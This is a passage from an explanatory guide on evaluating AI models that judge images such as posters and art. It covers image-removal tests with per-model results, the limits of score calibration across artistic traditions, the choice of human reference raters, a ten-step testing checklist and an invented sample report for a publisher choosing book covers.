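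Both studies used text, but posters and political cartoons also contain arguments. A tester can make two versions of a poster that differ only in their slogans, which are opposite in meaning but equal in length, and ask only about the layout. If the score changes, the judge is probably scoring the message. A model's character can change when its developer updates it, so a report should name the exact version.

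### Whether the judge uses the picture

A judge can write a plausible critique of a poster from the brief alone. The black-rectangle test in MM-JudgeBias checks for a related fault in models that score written answers from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues also tried an unrelated image and a missing question. They measured each effect as

drop = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

with any rise in the score counted as zero. A judge that goes from 9 to 3 when the image disappears has a drop of 6/8, or 0.75. A drop of 1 means that the score fell all the way to the minimum.

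| Judge | Black rectangle instead of the image | Unrelated image | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Most judges detected a wrong image more reliably than a missing one. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with extended reasoning than without it, at 0.68 against 0.54 for the black rectangle. But o3 also reasons at length and did badly, so reasoning alone isn't enough. The larger of two versions of LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge, was slightly less reliable overall than the smaller one, so size didn't guarantee reliability either.

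Demanding a score for an answer that nobody could check may seem unfair, so Lee and colleagues let three of the judges decline. Those judges declined in 7% to 26% of cases, and their results on the rest were much the same.

Some judges became somewhat more reliable when told to inspect the question, the image and the answer separately before scoring. On a scale where 1 is ideal, overall reliability rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for a small Qwen model and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but barely changed for LLaVA-Critic.

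An evaluator can test an AI judge of art in a few minutes by sending it the usual brief with a black rectangle, then with a picture made for another brief. If the critique still praises the "confident use of colour", the judge is basing its critique on the brief instead of the image.

### What calibration can and can't repair

To match VULCA's scores to human ratings, a step called calibration, Yu and colleagues used

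adjusted score = 1 + 4 × sigmoid(a × S + b)

where S is the judge's score, and a and b are numbers chosen to bring the results as close as possible to human ratings. The formula keeps every result between 1 and 5. With invented values of 1 for a and −3.2 for b, a score of 3.4 becomes 3.2 and one of 4.4 becomes about 4.1.

They fitted the curve to 295 critiques that people had scored and tested it on another 155. The average distance from the human score fell only slightly, from 0.454 to 0.446 points. It grew by more than 6% for Islamic and Indian art, though the test included only 18 critiques of Islamic works.

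A single curve can't remove a bias against one group, because it receives only the score. Suppose people rate three pictures from each of two traditions 2, 3 and 4, while a judge scores one tradition half a point too high and the other half a point too low:

| People's rating | Judge's score, tradition A | Judge's score, tradition B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

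A score of 2.5 could belong to a picture from A that people rate 2 or one from B that they rate 3, so the best single correction for both is to leave it at 2.5. A score of 3.5 also stays unchanged for the same reason, while 4.5 becomes 4 and 1.5 becomes 2. The average error falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but after correction A's pictures average 3.33 and B's 2.67, even though people rated the two traditions equally.

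The result is worse when one tradition dominates the sample. If nine out of ten pictures come from A, the curve that minimises the squared error turns 2.5 into 2.1 and 3.5 into 3.1. The error for A almost disappears, but the error for B rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The overall error falls to 0.12, so a developer who reported only that figure would announce a large improvement.

A separate curve for each tradition would fix this example by subtracting half a point from A and adding half a point to B. This requires enough human ratings from both traditions and a way to decide which one a picture belongs to. It also assumes that the raters were fair to both, because calibration reproduces any bias in their ratings.

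### Whose verdict counts as correct

Every test so far that measures error needs something to compare the judge with. A named group of raters, such as "24 readers over 50", is the most practical choice because others can then see whether the result applies to them. Answers from different groups have to stay separate. The *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* also has a public game in which visitors pick the best and worst pictures, and ACTION, a security research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says these choices inform the benchmark. The votes are evidence of what visitors like, but mixing them with the experts' answers would produce a standard that describes neither group.

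A tester with many raters should compare whole distributions, not just averages. If a judge predicts an even split between 5 and 6 for the poster that people rated either 1 or 10, each predicted vote would have to move four points to match the real result. That distance is a better measure of the error than the gap between the averages, which is zero. However, this method requires more raters, since five per poster are too few to show the shape of a distribution.

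The judge could also be built to predict one person's taste. *Assessing the Aesthetic Evaluation Capabilities of GPT-4 with Vision* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2024) tested predictions of both a group's average ratings and an individual's ratings. *What Do Vision–Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) found that multimodal models' internal features contain many aesthetic attributes, and that a weighted sum of those features, fitted to one person's ratings, could predict that person's taste without retraining the model. This method suits a photo app, though it needs access to the model's internals and ratings from each user. It doesn't help a committee choose one mural for a whole town.

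Market price may be a poor guide to visual preference, though it seems attractive because past sales already provide the data. *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 1,596 art prints that had sold for €10 to €395. Three people who didn't know the prices ranked the prints in each set of six. Only 24.2% of the pairs within sets had different prices, and in those pairs, most of the rankers preferred the more expensive print only 34.7% of the time.

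That is well below the 50% expected by chance. The raters may have preferred the cheaper prints, but they may also have favoured the pictures shown first, because they saw the sets in order of price, cheapest first. Ji and colleagues report this flaw, which shows why human raters need shuffled orders as much as models do. Even without it, a price also reflects the artist's name, the timing of the sale and the number of bidders.

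### If every group has its own winner

A manager might object that this reporting doesn't produce a decision. If the designers, older readers and younger readers each prefer a different cover, somebody still has to choose one to print, and a single score at least produces a winner.

Ranking designs by a single score settles disagreements between groups without showing whose preference lost. Suppose teenagers rate one mural for a library 8.6 and pensioners rate it 3.8, while a second mural gets 6.1 and 5.9. The first has the higher average, 6.2 to 6.0, but a library that wants every group of visitors to be reasonably happy should choose the second. The library needs each group's ratings to choose on that basis.

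The library should choose its rule before it sees the results, or the staff may pick whichever rule favours the mural they like. The rule can be as simple as "highest average, unless any group gives it less than 5". Often the groups will agree and the rule won't matter. When they disagree, a person has to take responsibility for the choice, which is a drawback of this approach.

### The checklist

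1. Write down the question, the audience and the rule for the final decision.
2. Find out whose ratings the judge learned from, and how much those people have in common with the audience.
3. Collect test works that resemble the real ones. Include briefs that ask for something unattractive, and enough works from each tradition, medium or group of people to report them separately.
4. Have people from the audience compare the test works in shuffled order, without names or prices.
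5. Pick a judge from a different family than the models whose work it will judge. If that isn't possible, measure the family's advantage.
6. Ask for comparisons, with every pair in both orders. If you need scores, fix the scale and ask about one criterion at a time.
7. Replace some pictures with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture, and check that the verdict collapses.
8. Run the blind-label test and the own-work test, and keep makers' names and feelings out of the real prompts.
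9. If you calibrate, compare the error for each group before and after.
10. Repeat a small version of the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

The report on the test can fit on one page. This one uses invented results for a publisher that wants help choosing covers for crime novels:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model, exact version, date and full prompt |
| Question | Which cover would readers over 50 rather pick up? |
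| Test works | 60 pairs: 42 photographic, 18 illustrated |
| Match with people | 24 readers over 50: 71%; 12 designers: 58% |
| Match between people | Two readers agree on 74% of pairs |
| Reversals | 9 of 60 after swapping; 3 of 60 with nothing changed |
| Black rectangle | Average score falls from 7.2 to 1.4 |
| Added remarks | "By a student": −0.1; "I made this": +0.6 |
| Weakest category | Illustrated covers: 10 of 18 pairs match readers |
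| Decision rule | Judge shortlists five covers, readers vote, art director decides |

This publisher can let the judge shortlist photographic covers, where it matches readers in about 78% of pairs. For illustrated covers, it is hardly better than chance, so people should make the shortlist.
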